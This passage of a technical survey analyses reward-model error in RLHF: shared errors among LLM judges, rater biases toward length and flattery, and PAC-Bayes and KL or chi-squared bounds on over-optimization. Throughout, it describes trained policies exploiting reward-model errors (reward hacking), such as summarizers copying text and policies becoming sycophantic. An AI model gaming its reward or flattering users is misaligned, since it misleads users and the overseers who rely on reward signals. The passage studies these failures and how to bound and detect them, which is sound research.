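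Other errors remained after RLHF training against an ensemble. The share of chat answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to about 50%. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the reward measured factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

An error that remains after ensembling may still be sampling error, because all 25 models learned a task from the same comparisons and shared any accidents of that sample. For example, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists, so the raters showed no sign of favoring them. The reward models apparently all generalized badly in the same way to answers unlike those in the data, and labels on such answers might have corrected the error. Rater preference is a more plausible explanation for length, because the preferred summaries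 were slightly longer than the rejected ones.

The amount of over-optimization measured also depended on the evaluator. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated some of the same policies with PaLM 2, which had not been trained on these comparisons. They found more over-optimization with PaLM 2 than with the larger T5 reward model, which had been trained on the same comparisons as the ensemble.

### Errors that judges share

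More recent studies measure how often different language models make the same mistakes as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model had to decide whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

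The average correlation between two models' errors was ρ = 0.39. By a standard formula, k judges with this correlation are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges, which gives 2.18 for the nine models. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise this number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. Human annotators also shared errors, but to a lesser extent, and their corresponding figure was 5.8. When the nine models compared pairs of responses, as reward models do, they were equivalent to only 2.0 independent judges.

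*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that another set of ten judges was equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, which implies an average error correlation of about 0.21. Mixing model families or prompt styles did not make the errors independent. Judges that differed only in training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

If all judges have similar error rates and correlations, ρ is the share of the variation in their errors that they have in common. Values of 0.2 to 0.4 would then mean that most of the variation is specific to each model. Some of this model-specific error may still be systematic, because a model's own mistakes may persist however many comparisons it learns from. Shared mistakes may also come from sampling error, since different models may lack the same data. In Kohli's study, a mistake that most people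 make counts as the correct answer. Agreement or disagreement among judges cannot reveal a bias that they and the raters all share.

### Length and flattery

Measuring rater bias requires comparing the raters' judgments with something other than those of more raters of the same kind. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons. Some of that disagreement must be noise and close calls. A clearer sign of bias is that crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that did not work, although they were told to reward honesty. Collecting more labels from people who do not check links would not correct this.

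*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers published evidence of two broader biases. Agreement with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of which response people prefer, and people also tend to prefer longer responses. The preference for length is harder to call an error, because longer answers sometimes contain more useful information. Two methods for removing the link between length and reward made reward models less accurate overall, and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people favored the longer response.

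Reward models add biases that people don't have. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested four reward models on responses altered to include a particular feature, and compared their preferences with people's. The mismatch was more than 50% for vague wording and for jargon, but only about 15% for structured formatting. The models and people had similar preferences for agreeable responses. Comparing a reward model with its raters can therefore reveal an excessive preference for jargon, but it cannot show that a preference they share is a mistake.

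Questions with known answers provide a standard that is independent of the raters. *One Bias After Another* (2026) started with questions for which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added an answer suggested by the user. All five reward models tested showed statistically significant sycophancy, though the four newer ones did much better than the oldest. This method detects deviations from the truth but does not show whether they come from the raters or the reward model. It also works only when someone knows the right answer, which is rare for advice on a business plan.

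Replacing human raters with AI models does not necessarily remove the bias. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma used Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy, to choose between responses. A reward model fitted to these choices still rewarded sycophancy. Because this reward model scores a list of named behaviors, the researchers could require that sycophancy never raise the score. They based this correction on their own judgment of which behaviors are bad, not on more labels.

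More capable AI judges have weaker biases, at least for length. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested judges on responses padded with harmless text. The measured bias toward the padding fell from 0.547 for a small Qwen3 model to about 0.13 for a MiniMax model. Switching to a better judge changes the source of the labels, so this improvement is little evidence of how more labels from the weaker judge would affect the bias.

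### Whether most of the error is systematic

None of these studies measures how much of a reward model's error is sampling error and how much is systematic. That would require the true reward of each response and an estimate of r_∞, the model that unlimited data would produce. In the experiments with synthetic raters, the true reward is known only because the labeler's preferences define it, so rater bias is zero. The experiments with human raters have no independent measure of the true reward for most responses.

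The shares of sampling and systematic error also depend on which policy produces the responses. If each answer's score in the flattery example also has an independent sampling error with a standard deviation of 0.1, sampling error accounts for 80% of the mean squared error under the reference policy, because the raters misjudge only the rare flattering answer. For a policy that flatters 80% of the time, it accounts for about 5%. Optimization can also increase the sampling share when there are many possible responses, because it can favor those whose labels were too high by chance. The widening gap in Bai's experiment suggests that this happens.

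Proxy errors have therefore not been shown to be mostly systematic, but there is good evidence that some are and that optimization can exploit them. Ziegler's summarizers, for example, learned to copy because labelers preferred copied text. Some systematic error is enough to distinguish the two KL terms, because a PAC-Bayes bound computed from labelers' judgments does not cover the labelers' bias, however small its share of the error.

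## Which conclusions carry over from PAC-Bayes to RLHF

PAC-Bayes conclusions that depend only on the change-of-measure inequality carry over to the KL penalty in RLHF, given an assumption about the reward model's errors. Those that rely on unbiased random samples of the loss hold, at best, for sampling error.

### A guarantee for every policy at once

A PAC-Bayes bound holds for all distributions Q at once, so it covers the one a learner keeps after a long search. The σ√(2KL) limit on the rise in proxy error likewise holds for all policies at once, because for a given reward model it depends on the policy only through the KL divergence from π_ref. The limit therefore applies to whatever policy reinforcement learning finds, no matter how many runs were discarded.

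The premise is a bound on the exponential moment of the errors under π_ref. In PAC-Bayes this bound follows from sampling, but in RLHF we have to assume it. Given the assumption, the RLHF limit is deterministic, so it needs no confidence level. The reference policy may also depend on the comparisons that trained the reward model, unlike a PAC-Bayes prior, which cannot depend on the sample. But each reward model has its own σ, so a developer who trains several and keeps one needs a σ that is valid for the one they keep.

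Mroueh derives a bound that uses the reward's scale under the trained policy and the KL divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π_ref‖π). Applying it to the proxy error would let the developer measure errors on the trained policy's responses, which would be convenient. But the error's scale changes with every candidate policy, so the developer would have to establish it again after each round of optimization. KL(π_ref‖π) can also be much larger than KL(π‖π_ref). For a policy that keeps the best of 16 responses, KL(π‖π_ref) is at most 1.8 nats, while the upper bound on KL(π_ref‖π) is 12.2 nats.

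### Picking the best of n

In PAC-Bayes, picking one of n candidates under a uniform prior gives a KL term of ln n nats. The RLHF counterpart is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from π_ref and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Suppose the learned reward's errors on the n responses are independent, mean-zero and sub-Gaussian with scale σ.

We can apply the change-of-measure inequality to the n positions in the list. P gives each position probability 1/n, Q puts all its probability on the selected position, and f is t times the error at each position. The KL is ln n, and the last term, averaged over draws, is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t and choosing the best t shows that the selected response's average error is at most σ√(2 ln n). This is also the standard bound on the expected maximum of n such errors.

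The policy KL leads to almost the same formula. Selection moves the distribution over lists and positions by ln n nats, and discarding the n − 1 rejected responses cannot increase the divergence, so the policy KL is at most ln n. To get the exact value, rank responses by their learned reward. If there are no ties, a response from π_ref has a percentile u that is uniform between 0 and 1, while the best of n has the density nuⁿ⁻¹. The policy KL is the average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) under that density. Since the average of ln u is −1/n, this gives

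KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. Without ties, the KL divergence of the chosen response from the base policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, and ties can only lower it. Including the rejected responses raises the divergence to log n, a difference of less than one nat. If the reward model's errors have mean zero and are σ-sub-Gaussian under the base policy, then for n = 16 the log n formula limits the average error of the chosen response to 2.36σ, and the smaller formula limits it to 1.92σ. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ and the system selects on them alone, the average is 1.77σ.

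So the ln n term carries over when the noise is independent. If the noise comes from individual raters, averaging 100 ratings per response reduces σ tenfold, and a new panel would not repeat the scores that were high by chance. If the noise is independent of the true reward, a truly better response is at least as likely to be selected as a worse one, so selection cannot lower the expected true reward below the reference policy's.

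This changes when raters share a bias. In the flattery example, a list of 100 answers from the reference policy contains at least one flattering answer 63% of the time, and noise-free ratings always select one from these lists. The true reward falls from 0.498 to 0.373. Adding raters would make them more likely to select a flattering answer from these lists, and a second panel would agree with the first. The σ√(2KL) limit still holds if σ includes the bias, but more ratings don't shrink that part of σ.

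Mroueh also considers errors of size at most ε on every response. Best-of-n selection can then raise the average error by at most 0.94ε for n = 4 and 1.56ε for n = 16, and this bound approaches 2ε as n grows. If nothing more is assumed about the errors, even a small n can therefore produce much of the maximum increase.

### More data and a weaker penalty

The best weight on the KL in Catoni's bound falls as the sample grows. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for a stronger penalty based on the chi-squared divergence. Under its guarantee, developers can lower β in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

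Their bound has one term proportional to β, for the reward lost to the penalty, and another proportional to ε²/β, for over-optimization. ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's responses. The β that minimizes the bound is therefore proportional to ε. They assume that the true reward is among the functions the learner can choose from, so ε is entirely sampling error and shrinks like 1/√n.

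If the reward model also has systematic error, the same algebra shows that the best β falls more slowly than 1/√n. Suppose that at 10,000 comparisons, sampling and systematic error contribute equally to ε². At a million comparisons, the best β is only 29% lower than at 10,000, whereas without systematic error it would be 90% lower. More data beyond that point barely changes it. A developer who kept lowering β in proportion to 1/√n would make the over-optimization term grow again, because the systematic part of ε² stays fixed while β shrinks.

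### A poor prior and a poor reference policy

A PAC-Bayes prior that favors bad hypotheses makes the KL larger and the bound looser, but the bound still applies to the actual expected loss. If the learner keeps Q equal to P, the empirical loss measures how bad P is.

The RLHF bound limits only the rise in error relative to π_ref. If a reference policy always flatters the author of the business plan and training leaves it unchanged, the policy KL is zero and the error does not rise. But the rated reward is still 0.8 and the true reward 0.3. The bound does not include this error of 0.5 because it was present before training. Choosing another reference policy also changes σ, which describes errors on that policy's responses, so a poor reference can undermine the bound's assumption about those errors as well as loosen the bound.

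In one branch of the theory, a poor reference policy only increases the amount of data needed. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) measure coverage in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, meaning how well errors on the reference policy's responses predict errors elsewhere. Poor coverage increases the data their method needs in its first stage, but it does not multiply the data needed for each later improvement. They too assume that the learner can represent the true reward.

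For language models, the necessary coverage constant C can be too large to be useful. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) describes a common condition, under which no policy may make any response more than C times as probable as π_ref does. If some response has a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ under π_ref, C has to be at least e¹⁰⁰⁰. A weaker condition applies this limit only to policies within a given KL divergence of π_ref. But a policy within 10 nats can give that response a probability of 1%, so the required C falls only by a factor of 100. The weaker condition helps only if the model cannot represent such policies.

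### Low held-out error and a good policy

A PAC-Bayes bound on a reward model's held-out error can limit how often the model will misrank new pairs, provided that the pairs come from the same source as the training data. A policy optimized against an accurate reward model may still be bad, because RLHF does not ensure that the reward model's error stays low on the optimized policy's responses.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple counterexample. There is one good response with a true reward of 0 and K bad ones with a true reward of −1, but the reward model gives each bad response a score of 1. Suppose the reference policy gives a bad response once in 1,000 attempts. The reward model's mean squared error is then 0.004, and it ranks about 99.8% of pairs correctly, counting ties between equally good responses as correct. With β = 0.1,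 the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a bad response by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so it gives a bad response 96% of the time. This happens at a policy KL of about 6.4 nats, even with bounded rewards and a KL penalty.

Fluri and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. For a fixed data distribution, a sufficiently low expected error guarantees a good policy. But however low the required error, some data distributions allow a reward model to meet it and still lead to a bad policy. They show that similar problems persist when training penalizes distance from a reference policy. In the counterexample above, making bad responses rarer lowers the average error, but a slightly smaller β is enough to make the trained policy produce them again.

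Labeling more of the reference policy's responses is an inefficient way to correct the reward model. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyze a rule that corrects it only on labeled responses. With 1,000 different bad responses and the numbers above, their theorem implies that, with at least 95% probability, the optimized policy would still give a bad response more than a fifth of the time after 1.8 million labels. This case is pessimistic because real reward models generalize from one bad response to similar ones.

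Their alternative is to choose responses to label that could become common after a plausible correction to the reward model. For each response, they find its highest probability under any policy optimized against a reward close to the current one, then sample in proportion to those probabilities. In the example, about 20,000 labels are then enough. In tests on clinical note writing and a controlled sycophancy task, labels chosen this way reduced reward hacking, while labels on the original model's responses did not. The theory assumes that the true reward lies within a known distance of the current reward model, an assumption they acknowledge usually cannot be verified.

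A reward model can also rank every response correctly and still make the true reward rise arbitrarily slowly, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves. Policy gradient methods learn from differences between the scores of sampled responses, so if the scores are almost equal, the updates are tiny even when the ranking is perfect. A less accurate reward model with more varied scores can therefore train a better policy in the same time.

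### Faster learning with a KL penalty

Recent theorems show that the RLHF penalty reduces the amount of data needed for the KL-regularized objective, as one might expect if the KL term in PAC-Bayes protects against overfitting. Without a penalty, the data needed to come within a gap g of the best policy's value grows like 1/g². Zhao and colleagues proved that for the KL-regularized objective it grows like 1/g when g is small, whether the data are ratings or comparisons. Halving the gap then takes twice as much data instead of four times as much. Their lower bound shows that, up to constants, the faster rate can begin only when g falls below β.

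The improvement comes from the KL penalty, which makes the optimal policy π* change smoothly with the reward. A small reward error therefore moves the policy only slightly, and near the maximum the objective falls roughly in proportion to the square of that movement. If the error is small compared with β, the loss in the objective is roughly the error's variance under π*, divided by 2β. Sampling errors shrink like 1/√n, so this loss shrinks like 1/n. Without the penalty, the optimal policy no longer changes smoothly, and an arbitrarily small error can switch it from the best response to another one.

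Later work extended the result to learners that collect data as they go. These results concern regret, which is the gap between the best policy's value and the learner's, summed over all rounds. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an algorithm can keep regret logarithmic in the number of rounds without the earlier coverage condition. Their algorithm adds a bonus to responses whose reward is uncertain to encourage exploration.

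*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) proves a nearly logarithmic regret bound for a method closer to ordinary RLHF. The method needs no such bonuses because the penalty itself keeps the policy trying a range of responses. However, the bound contains the factor exp(2/β). For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, this is about 2 × 10¹⁷, so the bound is of little use at the weak penalties common in practice.

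A weak penalty can also delay the benefit. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that chooses among K actions with no known similarities. Its regret grows nearly logarithmically only after about K/β² rounds. Before that, regret grows like the square root of the number of rounds, as it does without a penalty. With β = 0.05, the change comes after about 4,000 rounds for 10 actions and 400 million for a million actions. Language models can generalize between similar responses, so we cannot simply set K to the number of possible responses.

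All these fast rates apply to reward minus the penalty. Ji and colleagues point out that an algorithm with logarithmic regret on this objective may do poorly on reward alone. Suppose two responses have rewards of 1 and 0, the reference policy chooses equally between them, and β is 1. The optimal regularized policy picks the better response 73% of the time. A learner that finds this policy immediately has no regularized regret, but its expected reward is 0.27 below the maximum in every round. In earlier analyses that measured reward alone, the learner still needed data on the order of 1/g².

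The theorems also assume realizability, which means that the learner's set of reward functions contains the true one. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, drop this assumption. Let ζ be the largest error, over all prompts and responses, of the best reward function in the set. After T rounds, their bound on the average regret per round is proportional to

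(1/β) · [d · ln(N·T/δ)/T + ζ²],

where N is the number of reward functions in the set and d measures how often new responses can surprise a learner that uses it. The first term in the brackets disappears as T grows, if d grows slowly enough. The second does not, and halving β doubles its contribution. If ζ is 0.1 and β is 0.05, ζ²/β is 0.2, on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

The square law that produces the fast rate implies that the loss persists here, though this upper bound alone does not prove it. More data does not reduce the variance of the systematic error, so a loss of about that variance divided by 2β remains. The result also requires the algorithm to know ζ, although Hong and colleagues describe a way to try several values. They assume light-tailed noise and observed rewards that are correct on average. If the observations are scores from biased raters, the regret is measured in the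 rated reward, and ζ does not include the raters' bias.

An imperfect reward model can still reduce the data needed if people make the final judgment. In *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) use existing reward models to suggest which policies should generate responses, then learn from human comparisons of those responses. Good suggestions reduce regret early, and learning from human labels eventually corrects for bad ones. They prove that, under a KL penalty, any candidate policy whose value is close to the best policy's also covers that policy's responses. The constant in this result again involves exp(2/β) for rewards between 0 and 1, and they too assume realizability.

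### A chi-squared penalty

Held-out error fails as a guide because KL only weakly penalizes large increases in the probability of rare responses. Making a response 22,000 times as probable adds only 10 to its log ratio. Huang, Zhan and colleagues add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the ratio itself. Apart from constants, this divergence is the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over responses from π. In the heavy-tailed example, the shift that added only 0.15 nats to the KL adds 100,000 to this average.

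This quantity matters because, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_π[|e|] ≤ √(E_π[π/π_ref]) · √(E_ref[e²]).

The right side is essentially the reward-shift term in Tang and colleagues' theorem when the reward model is trained on the reference policy's responses. The bound doesn't require a limit on an exponential moment, so it allows heavy-tailed errors if their mean square is finite. The chi-squared penalty directly penalizes the term that connects held-out error to the policy's performance, while the KL penalty does so only indirectly.

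Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example that has four responses and n comparisons. The reference policy gives a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two rare responses with probability 1/(2n). One rare response is worth 1 and the other 0, but the learner does not know which. The fourth response is worth 0. With n = 1,000, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and the learner may then guess wrong. The table compares policies optimized for the wrong guess.

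| Policy | Safe response | Rare bad response | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 0.05% | 0.25 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 4% | 96% | 0.02 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.145 | 94% | 3% | 0.47 |
| KL plus chi-squared, β = 0.05 | 99% | 0.5% | 0.50 |

In this small example, a larger β nearly fixes the problem with the KL penalty. Huang and colleagues construct a more elaborate example in which no β does, because any β large enough to prevent over-optimization gives up too much reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, a KL penalty with β = 0.05 can make a response up to e²⁰ (about 500 million) times as probable. With the combined penalty, the maximum is on the order of 20.

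χPO applies the combined penalty through a small change to DPO. With a suitable β, the trained policy's true reward falls short of any other policy's by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n), where C is the other policy's average ratio to π_ref. For π_ref, C = 1, so with enough data the trained policy cannot be much worse than π_ref. The bound also has a factor of at least exp(2R), where R is the range of the true reward, because comparisons give little information about the size of a large reward difference. This factor is about 7 for R = 1 and about 22,000 for R = 5.

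The guarantee assumes that the model can represent the optimal policy under the combined penalty, or equivalently the true reward. It also assumes that raters' choices follow this reward apart from random noise. If the first assumption fails, part of ε² remains however many comparisons are collected. Some preferences fit no reward function, for example when raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. For general preferences, which can include such cycles, Huang and colleagues prove that no guarantee can depend only on how well the data cover one good policy. A version of χPO that trains against itself has a guarantee for general preferences, but it needs better coverage.

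If raters are biased, the "true reward" in the theorem is the rated reward. In the flattery example with β = 0.05, the combined penalty produces a policy that flatters about 5% of the time, compared with 80% under KL alone. The harm is much smaller, but the true reward still falls slightly, from 0.498 to 0.490. As with the KL penalty alone, every finite β leaves the policy worse than its reference on this prompt.

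## Certifying the reward that raters would give

If the ratings themselves are the target, rater bias doesn't count as an error, and a certificate is a lower bound on the policy's rated reward. PAC-Bayes theory provides such certificates for systems that choose from a short list of actions, such as recommenders, but these certificates rest on conditions that are harder to meet for a language model.

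### Logged actions with known probabilities

Sakhi and colleagues study learning from an old system's log, in which each of the n entries records a context, an action and a reward between 0 and 1. (They use costs from −1 to 0, the same numbers with the sign reversed.) The rewards are real outcomes, such as clicks, not a model's predictions. The old system chose its actions at random, and the learner knows the probability π₀(a|x) it gave each action a in each context x. This logging policy, π₀, also supplies the prior.

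The learner estimates a new policy's reward by importance weighting, which multiplies each logged reward by π(a|x)/π₀(a|x) and averages the results. If the new policy shows a film five times as often as the old policy did, each logged showing counts five times. The estimate is correct on average, but rare actions can distort it. If the old policy showed a film once in 1,000 visits and the new policy shows it half the time, the weight is 500, and a single click in a log of 10,000 visits adds 0.05 to the estimate.

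Clipping limits the weights by replacing π₀ with a threshold τ wherever π₀ is below τ. With τ = 0.1, the film's weight falls from 500 to 5. Since rewards are never negative, clipping can only lower the estimate on average, so a lower bound on the reward stays valid.

The older bound, from London and Sandler, is loose because its slack grows roughly as (1/τ) · √(KL/n). Sakhi and colleagues set τ to 1/K for K actions. Their dataset with the most actions has 101 actions and 29,444 logged contexts. On that dataset, the older bound's slack at 95% confidence is about 2.5 even if the learner keeps the logging policy and the KL is zero.

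Sakhi and colleagues derive two better bounds. The first applies a result of Catoni's to the clipped estimate and is provably never looser than the older bound. The second also subtracts a baseline from each reward before weighting and adds it back afterwards. With a baseline of 1/2 (ξ = −1/2 in their notation), the weighted quantities lie between −1/2 and 1/2 instead of between 0 and 1, which halves the part of the slack that comes from their variance.

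With the baseline, clipping also shrinks negative terms, which can push the estimate up. The learner can bound this bias using only the action probabilities, so the certificate subtracts that bound. With 101 actions, a uniform logging policy and a KL of 100 nats, the slack is about 0.5, compared with 9.4 for the older bound.

In the experiments described earlier, which had 10 to 101 actions and up to 153,700 logged contexts, only the bound with ξ = −1/2 guaranteed an improvement in every setting. The older bound never guaranteed one, and the Catoni bound usually did, except in some settings where the logging policy was sharply peaked. The tighter bounds also produced policies with higher actual rewards on test data. A company could deploy a new policy when its guaranteed improvement is positive, and otherwise keep collecting data with the old one.

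Neural network policies learned from logs can also have non-vacuous guarantees, as *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (Flynn, Reeb and colleagues, 2022) showed in a comparison of the existing bounds. The bounds were tightest when the prior came from data. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) explains that the prior matters so much because the KL term is small for any policy close to a well-chosen prior, whereas many other complexity measures depend on the whole class of policies.

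Two recent papers refine the method. Gouverneur and colleagues remove the need to fix the parameter λ before seeing the data, with almost no loss of tightness. The slack in their bounds still grows with 1/ε, or 1/√ε in one version, where ε is the smallest probability that the logging policy gives to any action.

*Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (Haddouche and Sakhi, 2026) builds on a 2024 estimator that needs neither ε nor a clipping threshold. The estimator replaces the weighted reward π · r/π₀ with (π/λ) · ln(1 + λr/π₀), which is almost the same when r/π₀ is small but grows only logarithmically when it is large. The slack is then (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/(λn). The paper extends this bound to systems that log data, retrain and redeploy many times. On an image dataset with 100 classes, dividing the same number of interactions among 100 deployments instead of one raised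 the final policy's average reward from 0.21 to 0.56, out of a possible 0.8. Each new policy tried good actions more often, so its log was more informative about them.

### Reweighting whole responses

An RLHF policy is harder to certify in this way. Raters would score the reference policy's responses and the developer would reweight the scores, but the action is now an entire response, and ε is the probability of the least likely one. A response of 200 tokens that each had a probability of 1/2 would have a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰, and many responses are far less likely. Methods that avoid ε still need the log to contain the kinds of responses that the new policy gives.

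Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* that the required number of samples is roughly exp(KL), where KL is the divergence of the target distribution from the one sampled. Here the target is the policy π, and the samples are responses from π_ref. The KL is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's responses. If most of these responses have a log ratio close to that average, each is about exp(KL) times as probable under π as under π_ref. A sample from π_ref must therefore contain about exp(KL) responses before it is likely to include many of that kind.

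exp(KL) is about 20 responses at 3 nats, 22,000 at 10 nats, and 10¹³ at 30 nats. These numbers are orders of magnitude and don't guarantee accuracy. To keep the average error below a tenth of the reward's root mean square, Chatterjee and Diaconis's upper bound requires 10,000 times as many responses, though they did not try to make the bound tight. If a developer collects only 1% of exp(KL) responses, the chance that the weights average close to 1, as they should, is at most about 10%.

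The rule fails when the log ratios vary widely. In an earlier example, a policy reached a KL of about 10 nats by giving 1% probability to a single response that π_ref almost never produces. If the policy otherwise matches π_ref, a modest sample is enough to estimate its average reward to within about 0.01, because that response can change the average by at most 0.01.

For a language model, the KL of a response is the sum of the KLs of its tokens. An average of 0.05 nats per token gives 10 nats for a 200-token response and 30 nats for a 600-token one. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) describes the same problem in reinforcement learning on old samples, where small changes in token probabilities multiply over a response until a few samples dominate each update. The usual warning sign is a low effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². This is close to the actual number of samples when the weights w are nearly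 equal, and it falls toward 1 when one weight dominates.

A high effective sample size can be misleading. If the sample contains none of the policy's typical responses, every weight is small and the effective sample size doesn't reveal the problem. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against relying on the estimate's measured variance for a related reason.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, met this problem when they compared five policies on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts, with GPT-5 standing in for the human raters. Adjusting the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the log to over 80%, but the reweighted estimates still ranked pairs of policies correctly only 47% of the time. For policies that differed meaningfully from the logging policy, only 19–49% of the logged responses resembled the new policy's typical ones.

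The probabilities were also unreliable. One of the five policies was a copy of the logging policy, so its weights should all have been 1 and its effective sample size 100%, but the calculated effective sample size was 26%. Developers who use a model through an API often cannot obtain these probabilities at all.

Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, compare responses by meaning instead of using probabilities. They represent each response as a vector, then weight the labeled responses from the old model so that, as a group, they lie as close as possible to the new model's responses. In simulations with increasing differences between the two models, this method had the smallest errors of those they tried. They prove that the estimate converges to the right value if either the weights or an automatic judge's scores do, but they do not give a lower bound that holds for a particular sample.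 The method also assumes that responses with similar vectors have similar ratings, but a single wrong digit may ruin a calculation while barely changing its vector.

### Checking the reference policy for errors

A developer could instead certify something simpler, the rate of responses that raters would reject as errors. Suppose raters check 10,000 of the reference policy's outputs on different prompts and find no errors. If the true error rate p were above 0.0003, the chance of finding no errors would be below 5%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that p is at most 0.0003.

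The policy KL limits how much worse the trained policy can be. By the data-processing inequality, sorting responses into errors and acceptable responses cannot increase the divergence, so the trained policy's error rate q must satisfy

q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] ≤ KL(π‖π_ref).

At 0.1 nats, q can be as high as 2.8%, nearly 100 times the limit for the reference policy. At 3 nats it can be 45%. Beyond 8.1 nats, which is ln(1/p), the policy can make an error every time and still satisfy the inequality. No tighter limit is possible from the same information, because a policy that raises the probability of errors and otherwise leaves π_ref unchanged reaches this one exactly.

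The guarantee improves very slowly with more checks. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 10% would take about 1.7 million clean outputs if the KL is 1 nat and about 2 × 10⁴⁵ if it is 10 nats. The developer also has to know the KL, which is an average over the policy's responses. A finite sample can miss a rare response with a very large log ratio, so the measured KL may be lower than the true KL.

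### The reward-shift term

Tang and colleagues' bound uses a reward model instead of reweighted ratings. Its reward-shift term is C√L, where C is the coverage coefficient and √L is the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training data. If those data come from π_ref and the prompts are unchanged, C² is the average of π/π_ref over responses from the policy π.

The policy KL sets a minimum for C. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so ln C² is at least the average of ln(π/π_ref), which is the policy KL. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, uses the same inequality to show how many samples reweighting needs. It follows that

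C · √L ≥ exp(KL/2) · √L.

Suppose the reward model's root-mean-square error is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Once the KL exceeds 2 · ln 10, or about 4.6 nats, the reward-shift term is at least 1 and the bound is vacuous. Keeping the term at 0.1 with a KL of 10 nats would require a root-mean-square error below 0.0007. These figures assume the smallest possible C for a given KL, and C can be far larger. If the policy gives a 1% probability to a response that has a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ under π_ref, the KL is still about 10 nats, but C is at least 10²¹⁵.

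L usually can't be estimated from pairwise labels, but if the target is a numerical rating, a developer could estimate L by having two independent raters score each response. The developer would subtract each rating from the reward model's score and multiply the two differences. The raters' random disagreements cancel on average, so the mean product is the squared error.

The estimate has its own sampling error, however. With 10,000 responses and a measured root-mean-square error of 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that the true error is at most 0.16, which would make the certificate vacuous beyond 3.7 nats.

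The σ√(2KL) limit on the rise in error looks much better. It is 0.45 when σ = 0.1 and the KL is 10 nats, but it depends on an assumption about rare errors that a sample from π_ref cannot confirm.

### Fresh ratings of the finished policy

Recommenders rely on old logs because testing a bad policy on real customers is costly, and in medicine it can be dangerous. Landesberg and Narayan point out that with language models, generating text usually costs little compared with getting good judgments of it. A developer can run the finished policy on new prompts without releasing it, and ask raters to score its responses.

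No change of measure is then necessary. Draw n prompts at random, take one response to each, and have one rater from the pool score each response between 0 and 1. Since the developer fixed the policy before collecting the scores, Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

rated reward ≥ average score − √[ln(1/δ)/(2n)].

With 1,000 ratings and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.039. It contains no complexity KL, because the ratings did not influence the choice of policy, and no policy KL, because the responses come from the policy itself. The margin is therefore the same whether the policy is 10 nats from its reference or 1,000.

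Tang and colleagues' bound for a policy fixed in advance also has no complexity KL in its sampling term. It has a reward-shift term only because a reward model scores the responses, so that term disappears if raters score them instead.

The table compares the two bounds based on reference responses with fresh checks of the finished policy. The second column applies if raters found no errors in 10,000 reference responses. The third gives the smallest possible reward-shift term for a root-mean-square error of 0.1. The last applies if raters found no errors in 1,000 responses from the finished policy.

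| Policy KL (nats) | Error rate, from reference outputs | Reward-shift term | Error rate, from fresh outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.8% | 0.11 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 18% | 0.16 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 45% | 0.45 | 0.3% |
| 6 | 80% | 2.0 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 100% | 14.8 | 0.3% |

At 0.1 nats, fresh checks already give a limit about one-ninth as large with a tenth of the labels. A thousand ratings is also small compared with the 60,000 labels Ziegler and colleagues used for each set of summarizers.

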